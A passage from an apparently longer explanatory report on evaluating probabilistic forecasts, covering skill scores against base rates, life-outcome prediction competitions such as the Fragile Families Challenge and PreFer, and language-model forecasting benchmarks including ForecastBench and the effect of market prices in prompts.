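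Testers can reduce these problems by counting independent events instead of questions. Paleka and colleagues recommend several separate test periods with different forecast dates, so that any one election is undecided in only one of them. Within a period, testers can group related questions when estimating the margin of error. *Forecasting Brand Mentions in LLM Answers* had 162 answers from nine families of questions in each round of its main tests. To estimate uncertainty, it repeatedly drew nine families at random, with repeats allowed, and kept every translation and repetition of a question with its family. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives formulas for the same purpose that also use paired differences.

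Margins for neighbouring days or months can be correlated too. If each margin has a correlation of 0.5 with the next, and the correlation halves with each further step, a long series of N forecasts gives only about as much information as N/3 independent ones.

### Averages over rare and balanced events

Brier scores are also hard to compare or average when some events are much rarer than others. Mason (2008) notes that a forecaster soon learns that an event almost never happens, and can then get a low Brier score by giving it a probability near zero. Always stating the correct base rate scores 0.25 for an event that happens half of the time and 0.0475 for one that happens 5% of the time. Perfect forecasts score 0, so for the rarer event they improve on the base rate by only 0.0475.

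Paleka and colleagues illustrate the problem with 50 questions about rare events and 50 balanced questions. One forecaster predicts every rare event perfectly but gives only the base rate on the balanced questions. The other gives only the base rate on the rare events but scores 0.15 on the balanced questions, where the base rate would score 0.25.

| | Perfect on rare events | Better on balanced events |
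|---|---|---|
| Brier score, rare events | 0 | 0.0475 |
| Brier score, balanced events | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Average Brier score | 0.125 | 0.099 |
| Skill score from the average Brier scores | 0.16 | 0.34 |
| Average of the two skill scores | 0.50 | 0.20 |

The second forecaster has the better average Brier score, although the first knows the outcomes of half the questions. Using each category's own base rate as the reference doesn't change this ranking if the tester averages the Brier scores before calculating the skill score, as the fourth row shows. Calculating a skill score for each category and then averaging them, which is one of Hamill and Juras's proposals, puts the first forecaster ahead.

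That method gives a category with very little data the same weight as the others. Fifty questions at a 5% base rate contain 2.5 events on average, and about one time in 13 they contain none. One or two outcomes can then greatly change the skill score for rare events. If no events occur and the reference forecast is the test-period rate, the reference's Brier score is zero and the skill score is undefined.

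The logarithmic score narrows the gap because it penalises errors near 0 and 1 more heavily. If the second forecaster reaches a Brier score of 0.15 on the balanced questions with calibrated forecasts of about 0.82 and 0.18, the average logarithmic scores are 0.347 for the first forecaster and 0.338 for the second, nearly a tie. Which forecaster is more useful depends on what the rare events are. The first would be better for deciding whether to evacuate a town, and the second for betting on close elections.

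## How hard the base rate is to beat when predicting lives and societies

For many events in people's lives, the best forecasts from large groups of researchers have been only slightly better than predicting the average for everyone. Experts on politics and social change have often failed to beat simple rules such as predicting no change. Some social outcomes are easier to predict, though, and the answer to a single well-chosen question can sometimes predict an outcome better than thousands of other variables.

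### Six outcomes in American families

The Fragile Families study has followed thousands of children born in large American cities around 2000. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes the Fragile Families Challenge, a competition in which 160 teams used the study's data to predict six outcomes at age 15. Three were scores for the child's grades, the child's grit (perseverance) and the household's material hardship. The other three were yes-or-no events: whether the household faced eviction, whether the child's main caregiver lost a job, and whether that caregiver took part in job training.

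The teams had 12,942 variables on each of 4,242 families, mostly from interviews, tests and home visits between the child's birth and age 9. They also had the six outcomes for half of the families. The organisers kept back the outcomes of the others and scored the final submissions on families whose results nobody had seen. The measure was held-out R²:

R² = 1 − (squared error of the forecasts ÷ squared error of the training mean).

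The training mean is the average outcome among the families whose outcomes the teams could see. For a yes-or-no event, this mean is a base rate. The mean squared error is then the Brier score, so held-out R² is the skill score against the training base rate. For grades, grit and hardship, the reference forecast for every family is the average score.

The best submissions had an R² of 0.23 for hardship, 0.19 for grades, 0.06 for grit, about 0.05 for eviction and job training, and 0.03 for job loss. So the best of 160 attempts to predict job loss reduced the base rate's error by only 3%. These figures are slightly too high, because Salganik and colleagues chose the winners and measured their accuracy on the same families.

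A second reference, an ordinary regression with four variables, was harder to beat. The variables were the mother's race or ethnicity, marital status and education at the child's birth, and the outcome (or something close to it) at age 9. In *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach*, Domingue, Rahal and colleagues (2025) recalculated the results for the three yes-or-no events.

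| Event | Share of training families | R², four variables | R², best submission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job training | 23% | 0.049 | 0.050 |
| Job loss | 21% | 0.009 | 0.028 |
| Eviction | 6% | 0.014 | 0.044 |

For job training, thousands of extra variables and the work of 160 teams added almost nothing to the accuracy of the four-variable model. That model also beat many of the submissions. The teams used a wide variety of methods, but their forecasts were closer to each other than to the actual outcomes, and combining them did not help much.

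*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites studies in which forecasts based only on a person's neighbourhood or district, or on a single variable, do about as well as far more complex ones. A complex model that merely matches district rates may not distinguish between two people in the same district.

The Fragile Families Challenge was also an easy test in one respect, because it involved hardly any distribution shift. The teams learned from 15-year-olds in the same study and survey wave as those whose outcomes they had to predict. A welfare agency would have to learn from one generation of children to predict outcomes for the next.

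### Experts on politics, society and war

Forecasts of politics and social change do have to deal with shifts over time. The best-known study is *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) by the psychologist Philip Tetlock. Between the 1980s and 2003, Tetlock collected more than 80,000 probabilities from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. Most questions had three possible answers, such as whether something would increase, decrease or stay about the same.

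The experts were less well calibrated than a forecaster who gives each of the three answers a probability of one third. Events they called impossible or nearly impossible happened about 15% of the time, and events they called certain failed to happen more than a quarter of the time. But like the overconfident forecaster C, they still had information, since their "certain" events happened far more often than their "impossible" ones. Tetlock found no subject on which the experts clearly beat crude extrapolation from the recent past, and formal statistical models did better still.

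In 2023 Igor Grossmann and colleagues in the Forecasting Collaborative published a similar test of social scientists, *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change*. They gave teams past data on subjects such as life satisfaction, political polarisation, racial bias and the mood of social media posts. In the first tournament, 86 teams made 359 sets of monthly forecasts for the coming year. In the second, six months later, 120 teams made 546 sets using newer data. The reference forecasts were the historical average, a random walk (a form of persistence) and a straight trend line.

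On average, the social scientists were no more accurate than these simple statistical models, or than the combined forecasts of 802 members of the public. The first forecast year began in spring 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic, so the teams could reasonably have expected unusual changes. Teams did better if they had expertise in the subject, used simpler models and based their forecasts on earlier data. Some teams therefore had skill that the averages don't show, although any group of top teams chosen afterwards will also include some that were lucky.

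When forecasting armed conflict, a prediction of "no change" has been hard to beat, partly because of how researchers scored the forecasts. VIEWS, a conflict-forecasting project, ran a competition to predict how monthly deaths in African conflicts would change between October 2020 and March 2021. One of its measures considered both the size of each error and whether the forecast had the right direction. On this measure, a model that always predicted no change beat every submitted model.

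Johannes Bracher and colleagues explained this result in *Direction augmentation in the evaluation of armed conflict predictions* (2023). The measure often rewards forecasters for reporting a smaller change than they expect, so a forecast of zero can score better than an honest one. A proper score, such as the Brier score, removes this incentive. Losing to "no change" is therefore weak evidence that the teams knew nothing.

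The next competition, described by Hegre, Vesco and colleagues (2024) in *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge*, required teams to predict the uncertainty as well as the number of deaths. According to one of the entries, *Forecasting Densities of Fatalities from State-based Conflicts using Observed Markov Models* (2024), teams forecast deaths in each country and month from July 2024 to June 2025 and had to submit everything by the end of June 2024. The deadline prevents teams from using later events. Including uncertainty also makes a fairer historical reference possible, because a simple forecaster can give the spread of a country's own recent monthly death tolls instead of predicting no change.

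### Births in the Netherlands

Having a child is much easier to predict than losing a job. *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of PreFer, a competition to predict which Dutch residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child between 2021 and 2023. For the people whose outcomes they had to predict, the teams had only data from 2020 or earlier.

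The competition used two data sources. A long-running survey had more than 30,000 variables, including people's plans for children, but its training data included outcomes for only 987 people. Official registers covered the whole population, with records of income, work, education, housing, relatives, neighbours and colleagues, and provided training data on about 4 million people. For the survey, 147 participants in 41 teams submitted 69 valid models, and 12 teams submitted 11 for the registers.

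The main measure was the F1 score, which combines the share of actual parents that a model identifies with the share of its predicted parents who had a child. Sivak and colleagues also report R², defined as in the Fragile Families Challenge. The table adds base-rate forecasters, whose results follow from the share of people who had a child, which was 15% in the registers and 22% in the survey.

| Data and forecast | R² | Logarithmic score | AUC | F1 |
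|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registers: base rate | 0 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Registers: six demographic variables | 0.15 | 0.34 | 0.79 | 0.19 |
| Registers: best model | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.89 | 0.59 |
| Survey: base rate | 0 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Survey: six demographic variables | 0.01 | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.25 |
| Survey: plans for children | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.85 | 0.64 |
| Survey: best model | 0.53 | 0.29 | 0.89 | 0.76 |

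The best models clearly beat the base rate, but they beat the simple references by less than the F1 scores suggest. On the register data, the best model's F1 is three times that of a model using six demographic variables (age, age squared, sex, partnership, education, and a combined measure of children and the youngest child's age). F1 depends, however, on the cut-off above which a model predicts a birth. The demographic model predicts a birth only when the probability exceeds 50%, which is rare when 15% of people have a child, whereas several teams chose their cut-offs to maximise F1. Predicting a birth for everybody would give an F1 of 0.26, higher than the demographic model's 0.19, without using any information about individuals.

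R² gives a fairer comparison because it uses the probabilities themselves. A forecaster with an R² of R has a skill score of (R − r) ÷ (1 − r) against a reference with an R² of r. This score is 0.24 both for the best register model against the demographic variables (0.20 ÷ 0.85) and for the best survey model against the question about plans (0.15 ÷ 0.62).

The survey asked people whether they expected to have more children and, if so, how soon. A simple regression on those answers alone had an R² of 0.38, and only 38% of the submitted models had a higher F1 score. When Sivak and colleagues removed the answers from the best survey model, its F1 fell from 0.76 to 0.65. Removing them from a model that used all the survey's variables from 2017 to 2020 lowered its F1 from 0.71 to 0.54, which was worse than the simple regression.

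The demographic model on the survey shows that a model can rank people better than chance and still be poorly calibrated. Its AUC was 0.69, but its logarithmic score was worse than that of the base rate. Its predictions were correct for 75% of people, while predicting that nobody would have a child would have been correct for 78%.

The two base rates differ because of missing answers. The researchers knew the outcome for people who reported a new child before leaving the survey early, but usually not for people who left without reporting one, so the survey data contain too many parents. A model trained on these data would predict too many births in the population. To compare the two sources fairly, Sivak and colleagues retrained the best survey model with outcomes from the registers and tested it and the register model on the same people. The survey model's mean squared error was 0.09 and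 the register model's was 0.12. When the researchers removed some parents to bring the base rate down to 15%, the survey model's error was still 0.02 lower, so the difference in base rates doesn't explain its advantage.

### Language models as risk scores

Language models can give probabilities about people without training on the outcome. Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Evaluating language models as risk scores*, tested 17 models on five tasks from the American Community Survey, a large government survey. They turned each person's answers into a short description and asked a multiple-choice question, such as whether the person's income was above $50,000. They took the model's probability for the answer "above" as the forecast. Because calibration depends on the population, they also stated in the prompts that the person had answered a survey of US residents in 2018.

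The forecasts on these tasks were informative enough to rank people well, as measured by AUC, but most were badly miscalibrated. Base models, which have learned only to continue text, gave probabilities that were too uncertain. Models further trained to follow instructions gave probabilities that were too extreme, like forecaster C's. A base-rate forecaster would have had a better ECE than these models.

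When the researchers instead asked instruction-trained models to state a numerical probability, calibration improved substantially and AUC, which measures ranking, fell slightly. Much of the miscalibration therefore came from how the researchers extracted the forecasts rather than from a lack of information about incomes or jobs.

These tasks are easier than forecasting a life. A person's income and occupation come from the same survey, so no time passes in which the person could fall ill or lose a job. The Dutch competition was a harder test for language models. One team rewrote register records as text and trained an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama to predict births from the text. Its F1 was 0.57, the same as that of a neural network built for life histories, while the best model, an ensemble of decision trees, got 0.59. F1 doesn't show whether Llama's probabilities were calibrated.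 The model was also small even for 2024, when the competition took place, and the secure computers that held the registers limited what the team could do, so the result is little evidence of how well the strongest models of 2026 would do.

*Large language models predict cognition and education* reports a more favourable result. Language models used childhood essays by people born in Britain in 1958 to predict the writers' cognitive ability and education, and did so about as well as, or better than, genetic data or expert assessments. This comparison is with other predictors, not with a base rate, and the paper notes that the school careers of people born in 1958 may not resemble those of pupils today.

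### Chance or inadequate data

These results could mean that life outcomes depend so much on chance and later events that nobody could predict them well, or that researchers have lacked the right variables, enough cases or good enough methods. In *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024) make this distinction precise by splitting a forecaster's expected squared error into two parts.

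Imagine grouping all people who have identical values on every recorded variable. Irreducible error is the average variance of outcomes within these groups. Learning error is the average squared gap between the forecast for a group and the group's true mean:

expected squared error = irreducible error + learning error.

A better method can reduce only the learning error. Irreducible error stays the same until someone changes the task, for example by recording new variables or predicting over a shorter period.

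The formula also shows what it takes to beat the base rate. A base-rate forecaster gives every group the same number, so its learning error is the variance of the groups' true means, which we can call V. Any other forecaster has the same irreducible error, so it beats the base rate only if its learning error is smaller than V. Its skill score is

(V − learning error) ÷ total variance of the outcomes.

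The best score for predicting grades in the Fragile Families Challenge was 0.19, but we can't tell from that score alone how much better a forecast using the same variables could have been. The variables might contain enough information for a score of only 0.20, or for one as high as 0.60.

Lundberg and colleagues looked for clues by interviewing 40 of the families, most of whom had children with much higher or lower grades than the winning model had predicted. To avoid leading the families, the main interviewer worked without knowing the grades. Some families described events after the child turned 9, when data collection stopped. One girl's father died unexpectedly, her mother became depressed, and she began to struggle at school. A boy at an online school did badly in the one term that counted, when he worked in the basement and played video games. His grades recovered after his mother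 sent him back upstairs.

Other stories included facts that the study could have recorded but didn't. One girl's mother was involved in illegal activities, but an elderly neighbour got the girl ready for school every morning, and the girl's grades were far better than predicted. Another girl had said at age 9 that she was "not very close" to her mother, the lowest of four options. The interview revealed fights, calls to the police and nights when her mother threw her out.

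The interviews show how irreducible error can arise, but not how much of the total error is irreducible. People can find a plausible cause for almost any outcome once they know what happened, and many children who lose a parent still get good grades. The researchers also found no short list of missing questions that would have greatly improved the forecasts.

Collecting more data doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Adding cases reduces only learning error. Adding variables reduces irreducible error, but it can increase learning error because there are more patterns to estimate. Lundberg and colleagues give the example of an expert who cuts the 12,942 variables to 1,000 and allows only pairs of them to interact. The model still has 500,500 parameters, but the training data included known grades for only 2,121 children.

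The Dutch competition tests these possibilities better because its organisers could change one thing at a time. They retrained the best register model on samples of different sizes. Its F1 was 0.50 with about as many people as in the survey and 0.59 with 4 million, but gains beyond 100,000 people were marginal. Different methods reached similar scores, and combining them didn't help. The five best register models all missed the same 21% of people who had a child. A lack of cases was therefore not the main obstacle, at least for these methods and variables.

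Missing information mattered more, as the results for people's plans show. Adding the register model's forecasts to a version of the survey model also raised its F1 from 0.63 to 0.68, so each source contained information the other lacked.

Sivak and colleagues then estimated how much chance would limit the forecasts. They simulated people whose births depended only on age, partnership, firm plans and biological luck in how quickly a couple conceives, whether the pregnancy continues and whether contraception fails. A model given each simulated person's age, partnership and plans scored an F1 of 0.86 to 0.94 on a dataset the size of the survey and 0.88 to 0.96 on one the size of the registers, depending on how many births resulted from failed contraception. The best models on the real data scored 0.76 for the survey and 0.59 for the registers.

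Only part of that gap is room for improvement. The simulated people never change their plans, separate from a partner or postpone a child because they lost a job, so the true limit on prediction is probably lower. But researchers may learn to predict some of what the simulation treats as luck, such as differences in fertility between people of the same age.

Yan and Rahal (2024), in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*, object to calling any error irreducible without specifying the information available. An outcome that is hard to predict from one set of variables may be easy to predict from another. Lundberg and colleagues' definition already allows for this because it concerns only the recorded variables. Some readers draw a bolder conclusion from the Fragile Families results, that nobody will ever predict such lives well, and the objection counts against that conclusion.

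Yan and Rahal's way of splitting the error assumes no distribution shift. Under concept shift, even a model that had learned every group's true probability in one generation would have some learning error in the next, and more data from the old generation would not remove it. Neither competition measured this, because both took their training and test cases from the same period.

Lundberg and colleagues recommend varying one part of a task at a time, such as the variables, the sample size or the outcome, and estimating both kinds of error where possible. If learning error is the main problem, scores should keep rising as researchers add cases or improve methods. If important variables are missing, scores should jump when someone records them. If neither happens across many attempts, chance becomes the better explanation. The test must also use people or events from a later period if it is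 to cover distribution shift. Sivak and colleagues suggest repeating their competition with new cohorts, which would allow this.

Forecasts registered in advance provide the strongest evidence, because nobody can adjust them after seeing the results. *Predicting how US public opinion on moral issues will change* publishes forecasts for 102 opinions and defines success beforehand as coming closer to the next survey's results than a benchmark forecast. For the 97 opinions with enough history, it also plans a comparison with the continuation of past trends.

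For births, the evidence so far suggests that missing information and chance limit prediction more than weak algorithms do. It is still unclear whether this holds for the six Fragile Families outcomes, because nobody has tried to predict them with millions of cases or found a variable as useful for them as people's plans for children are for predicting births.

### What makes the base rate hard to beat

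Rare events leave little room for improvement in the Brier score. Suppose a model finds a tenth of families whose risk of eviction is 18%, three times the average of 6%. The other families then have a risk of 4.7%. A housing charity could make good use of this, but the resolution is only 0.1 × 0.12² + 0.9 × 0.013², or 0.0016. Dividing that by the uncertainty, 0.06 × 0.94 = 0.056, gives a skill score of just 0.03. The best eviction forecasts in the Fragile Families Challenge scored 0.044, so they may have been more useful than one would guess from that score.

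Weak predictors have the same effect on common events. To compare different outcomes, Domingue and colleagues turn each set of forecasts into a biased coin that is equally hard to predict. They then calculate how much someone who knows the bias of the better forecasts' coin would win per dollar bet, at odds based on the worse forecasts' coin. Someone using the best Fragile Families models against the base rate would win 2.8 cents for job training, 1.4 cents for job loss and 0.7 cents for eviction. A casino's advantage at blackjack is about 1 cent. Someone using simple models with medical measurements would win 12 cents for heart disease and 62 cents for diabetes. Using age, sex and race to predict Americans' party affiliation in 1991, they would win 26 cents.

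Longer horizons leave more time for events like those in the interviews. In the Dutch competition, the best register model identified a larger share of the people who had a child in early 2021 than of those who had one later. The share fell fastest over the first few months, probably because many of the earliest births came from pregnancies that had begun before the data ended. Tetlock later wrote that his experts' accuracy fell towards chance for forecasts about five years ahead.

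A model trained on few cases may miss patterns that exist. Using the six demographic variables, the model had an R² of 0.15 when trained on 4 million people in the registers and only 0.01 when trained on 987 people in the survey. The two groups also differed, but a drop this large suggests that the small sample was part of the problem.

Few cases also make a real advantage hard to prove. For a calibrated forecaster who stays close to the base rate, the variance of the margin over the base rate is about 4 × edge × uncertainty. Putting this into the earlier formula for two standard errors gives a simple rule:

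number of independent cases ≈ 16 ÷ skill score.

Detecting a skill score of 0.23, as for hardship, takes about 70 families, while detecting one of 0.028, as for job loss, takes about 570. The best job-training forecasts improved on the four-variable model by about 0.0004. By the same approximation, confirming that improvement would take roughly 40,000 families, almost ten times as many as the study has.

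When outcomes persist, the long-run average is easy to beat, but the latest value is very hard to beat. Suppose one country in ten is at war in any month, and 95% of wars continue into the next month. If the number of wars is stable, a new war starts in about 0.6% of peaceful countries each month. A forecaster who says 95% for countries at war and 0.6% for the rest has a Brier score of 0.0097, against 0.09 for the base rate, for a skill score of 0.89. But this forecaster uses only whether each country was at war last month, and can't tell which peaceful country will go to war next. VIEWS asked its first competitors to predict changes in violence, so they got no credit for knowing where the wars already were.

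## Whether language models add information when forecasting world events

A language model learns from text written before its training cutoff, and a fair forecasting test uses events after it, so the test always involves a distribution shift over time. In tests published up to December 2026, models given only the question beat the base rate by a little or not at all. Systems also given news and market prices do much better, and their scores are now hard to tell apart from those of the best human forecasters. But a system can get a good score by repeating the market price.

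### Models given only the question

*Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) introduced Resolved Market Forecasting, a benchmark of 3,000 yes-or-no questions from the prediction market Polymarket, on subjects from sports to geopolitics. Six models gave a probability for each question based on its text, without search, news or market prices. About half of the questions resolved by the end of 2024 and the rest on or after 30 June 2025. The table covers the later questions. Its base rate is the share of those that resolved yes, which nobody could have known in advance.

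| Forecaster | Brier score | Skill score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.183 | 0.15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.186 | 0.14 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.189 | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.192 | 0.11 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.210 | 0.03 |
| Base rate | 0.216 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.234 | −0.08 |

The four Claude models clearly beat the base rate. The larger Qwen model did not differ significantly from it, and the smaller one did worse. Newer Claude versions did no better than older ones, and Opus 4.6 did slightly but significantly worse than Opus 4.1. Developers had released stronger models than these six by late 2026, so the results are a poor guide to how well the best models of that time could forecast the same questions.

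Li and colleagues also split Opus's Brier score into Murphy's three terms.

| | Resolved by end of 2024 | Resolved from mid-2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability term | 0.023 | 0.012 |
| Resolution | 0.048 | 0.034 |
| Uncertainty | 0.233 | 0.215 |
| Brier score | 0.207 | 0.193 |

Opus was better calibrated on the newer questions but worse at separating events that happened from those that didn't. Someone who looked only at calibration, or only at the Brier score, would conclude that its forecasts had improved. The skill score was nearly the same in both periods, at 0.11 and 0.10, because the two changes almost cancelled out and the newer questions had less uncertainty. The margins of error for calibration and resolution overlap between periods, so the changes may partly be chance. But a resolution of 0.034 on about 1,500 questions is far more than a base-rate forecaster would get by luck.

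Some of this resolution may come from giving low probabilities to the kinds of question that usually resolve no. Three of the four Claude models scored between 0.123 and 0.129 on weather questions, well below the pooled base rate's 0.216. But if 15% of the weather questions resolved yes, someone who always said 15% would score 0.1275. Li and colleagues compare the models only with the pooled rate, so we can't tell how informative the forecasts were about individual questions.

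The Claude models' errors were also more alike on the newer questions, where the average correlation between two models' squared errors was 0.75, up from 0.53 on the older ones. Li and colleagues suggest that the models were all hedging towards a base rate. Two forecasters who always give the same probability have perfectly correlated squared errors (unless they say 50%), but so do two forecasters with the same real information.

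### How leaked outcomes imitate information

A model can also score well because it has already seen the answers. Suppose a forecaster knows the outcomes of a share s of the questions from its training data and gives the base rate b for the rest. Its squared error is zero on the questions it knows and averages b(1 − b) on the others, if both sets have the same base rate. Its Brier score is therefore

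(1 − s) × b(1 − b),

and its skill score is s. A forecaster with no ability to predict anything would match Claude Sonnet 4.6's skill score of 0.13 if it remembered 13% of the outcomes. It would also be perfectly calibrated, since its forecasts of 0 and 1 are always right and its other forecasts equal the base rate.

Li and colleagues wanted the later questions to be new to all the Claude models, but they chose the June 2025 boundary to suit the earliest training cutoff rather than the latest. Only Opus 4.1's cutoff, March 2025, falls before that boundary. The cutoffs for Sonnet 4.5 (July 2025), Opus 4.6 (August 2025) and Sonnet 4.6 (January 2026) fall after it, so some of the later questions may not be new to those models. Some of these cutoff dates are estimates.

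The overlap matters most for Sonnet 4.6. About 488 of its 1,152 later questions resolved before its cutoff, so remembering 30% of those outcomes would be enough to explain its whole advantage over the base rate. For Opus 4.6, only 51 of 1,501 questions overlap. A base-rate forecaster that knew all 51 outcomes would have a skill score of about 0.03, while Opus 4.6 scored 0.11.

Sonnet 4.6 shows little sign of having memorized many outcomes. Its training data could have included hundreds more of them than Sonnet 4.5's, but it did no better on the same questions. All four models' training data could have covered the events that resolved by the end of 2024, yet their Brier scores on those questions were between 0.196 and 0.220. Opus 4.1 had the best score on the questions that resolved later, although its training data shouldn't have included any of their outcomes. Leakage is therefore a poor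 explanation for the Claude models' results as a group.

Outcomes can leak in other ways when researchers test a model on past events. A search tool may return an article written after the event, or an old page that someone has since updated. The choice of questions can also reveal the answer. If a tester in 2026 uses only resolved questions, and one asks whether something will happen by 2030, the event must already have happened, because the question could not resolve "no" before 2030. A model could use this selection rule to answer correctly without any information about the event.

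### Checking the result that most models lose to the base rate

Nel (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, tested five models on 300 questions from Kalshi, an American prediction market. The questions all resolved in October or November 2025, and 40% resolved yes. Only one model had a better Brier score than the 0.241 earned by always forecasting the base rate.

| Model | Answers correct | Brier score | Skill score |
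|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 69% | 0.227 | 0.06 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 64% | 0.339 | −0.41 |
| Qwen3-235B | 66% | 0.346 | −0.44 |
| Kimi-K2 | 67% | 0.347 | −0.45 |
| GPT-5.2 | 65% | 0.433 | −0.80 |

Ambiguous instructions may explain why these skill scores make four of the models look far worse than someone who always says 40%. Each model had to answer yes or no, then give a number from 0 to 100 for its confidence that the answer was "yes". The instructions also said that a model that was 70% confident should be correct about 70% of the time. A model that answers "no" and is 90% sure should write 10 under the first instruction, but might well write 90 after reading the second.

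GPT-5.2 almost certainly wrote 90 in such cases, since it gave only one number below 50 in 300 questions. If these numbers were its probabilities of "yes", it forecast that nearly every event would happen and would have been right about 41% of the time, whereas its written answers were right 65% of the time. We can work out roughly what those answers were from Nel's figures for accuracy, F1 and the number of events.

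| GPT-5.2's answer | Questions | Resolved yes |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 69 | 62% |
| No | 231 | 34% |

GPT-5.2 answered "no" to about 231 questions and gave nearly all of those answers a number above 50. Scoring these numbers as chances of "yes" treats a confident "no" as a confident "yes".

GPT-5.2's "yes" and "no" answers contain information. Their resolution is 0.23 × (0.62 − 0.40)² + 0.77 × (0.34 − 0.40)², or about 0.014, far more than two groups of this size would show by chance. Replacing each "yes" with 0.62 and each "no" with 0.34 would give a Brier score of 0.226 and a skill score of 0.06, the same as Claude's. This correction uses hindsight, but it fits only two numbers. If GPT-5.2's original numbers were read as confidence in its own answers, its Brier score would be roughly 0.25, close to the base rate's. The model was still overconfident, since its confidence averaged 80%.

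DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen probably mixed the two readings. If their numbers are treated as chances of "yes", they give the right answer on 46% to 52% of the questions, while the models' stated answers were right on 64% to 67%. Only Claude's numbers roughly fit its answers, with 66% right by the numbers and 69% by the stated answers. The negative skill scores are therefore poor evidence that the other four models lacked information, and the calibration errors Nel reports for them have the same problem.

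Claude's positive score is also weaker evidence than it looks, because its average margin over the base rate, 0.014, could easily be luck. Applying the earlier method for comparing forecasts question by question to Nel's binned results gives a standard error of about the same size. The evidence that Claude could sort more likely events from less likely ones is much stronger. Its resolution was 0.034, while ten groups drawn from 300 questions would show only about 0.007 by chance. A reliability term of 0.020 offset more than half of that resolution, so Claude's forecasts, like forecaster C's, were more informative than their score against the base rate suggests.

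### Parity with superforecasters

Developers can build a language model into a larger forecasting system. The system in *AIA Forecaster* searches the news, makes several forecasts of the same event, uses another model to reconcile them, and corrects the result for known biases. Systems of this kind are now competitive with superforecasters, people selected for their accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments.

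The main comparison is ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute. Every two weeks it releases 500 questions about future events, so no model can have seen the outcomes. Half are "market questions", taken from forecasting platforms such as Polymarket and Metaculus. The other half are "dataset questions", which a program generates from regularly updated data. One example is whether the Philippines will have more riots over a certain 30 days than its recent average. The two halves count equally toward the overall score.

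In autumn 2025, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that superforecasters led with an adjusted Brier score of 0.081, against 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5. They projected that models would catch up in November 2026. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The leading system, from Cassi AI, was statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters overall and ranked above them on market questions. Entries from xAI and Google DeepMind were also statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, and 17 entries ranked above superforecasters on an early leaderboard that covers only dataset questions.

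Cassi's p-value was 0.41, so a difference at least as large in the same direction would be common if Cassi and the superforecasters were equally accurate. Such a result could also occur if their accuracy differed by a useful amount, so "statistically indistinguishable" does not mean equal. The Forecasting Research Institute itself cautioned that the results fit parity better than an AI lead, that further outcomes could change them, and that the superforecasters had last made forecasts in 2024.

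*Not So Fast*, by Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects to the comparison. The superforecasters forecast only once, in July 2024, mostly alone and with little updating, whereas they normally work in teams and revise their forecasts. AI developers could keep improving their systems and entering again. According to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, one respondent to an earlier survey by the institute predicted that with enough attempts some system would eventually pass the human score by chance.

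Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* argues that dataset questions suit AI because they offer plenty of historical data and clear base rates. The Forecasting Research Institute partly agrees, and considers market questions a better test of human-like skill. For example, a system can do well on a dataset question about whether riots in the Philippines will exceed their average by looking up how often they have done so before, without knowing anything about current events there. Its forecast would beat a base rate pooled across questions, but not the question's own historical rate. Good Judgment adds that some market questions are much the same, such as one on whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record.

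### What a market price is worth

Market questions have a further problem, because the forecasters have access to the market's price. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices in its prompts. It repeated the price exactly on 26 of 122 questions, and its median difference from the price was half a percentage point. Its good score on market questions mostly reflects what human traders knew.

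Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated the score a forecaster would get by always repeating the market price. ForecastBench adjusts scores for question difficulty because its forecasters answer different questions. For market questions, it subtracts the market's squared error from the forecaster's and adds the market's average Brier score over all resolved questions. That average was 0.077 in August 2026, so a forecaster who always repeated the price would have scored 0.077. The superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.083 on 57 resolved market questions, where the market scored 0.100, so their adjusted score was 0.083 − 0.100 + 0.077 = 0.060.

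The leaderboard turns this into a "Brier Index", which Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, define as

(1 − √Brier score) × 100.

A perfect forecaster gets 100, and one who always says 50% gets 50. The institute's own descriptions confirm the two main parts of Dominus's method, which are the formula for the index and the use of the market's Brier score to measure difficulty.

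| Forecaster, market questions | Brier Index | Equivalent Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 50.0 | 0.250 |
| ForecastBench's own models, without the price | 51.5 | 0.235 |
| ForecastBench's own models, with the price | 68.1 | 0.102 |
| Repeating the price shown | 70.9 | 0.085 |
| Repeating the price on the day forecasts are due | 72.3 | 0.077 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 | 0.060 |
| Cassi's best entry | 76.6 | 0.055 |

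ForecastBench runs some ordinary models twice on the same questions, once with the market price and once without. Without the price, the models were barely better than someone who always says 50%, and they may even have been worse than someone who always gave the base rate. If 30% of the questions resolved yes, for example, always saying 30% would give a Brier score of 0.21 and an index of 54. Seeing the price raised the models' index by more than 16 points, but they would have scored higher still by repeating the price unchanged.

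The prices in the prompts are about ten days old when forecasts are due. In those ten days, the market's Brier score improves from 0.084 to 0.077 as news arrives. A system that looks up the latest price can therefore beat the price in its prompt without making any judgement of its own.

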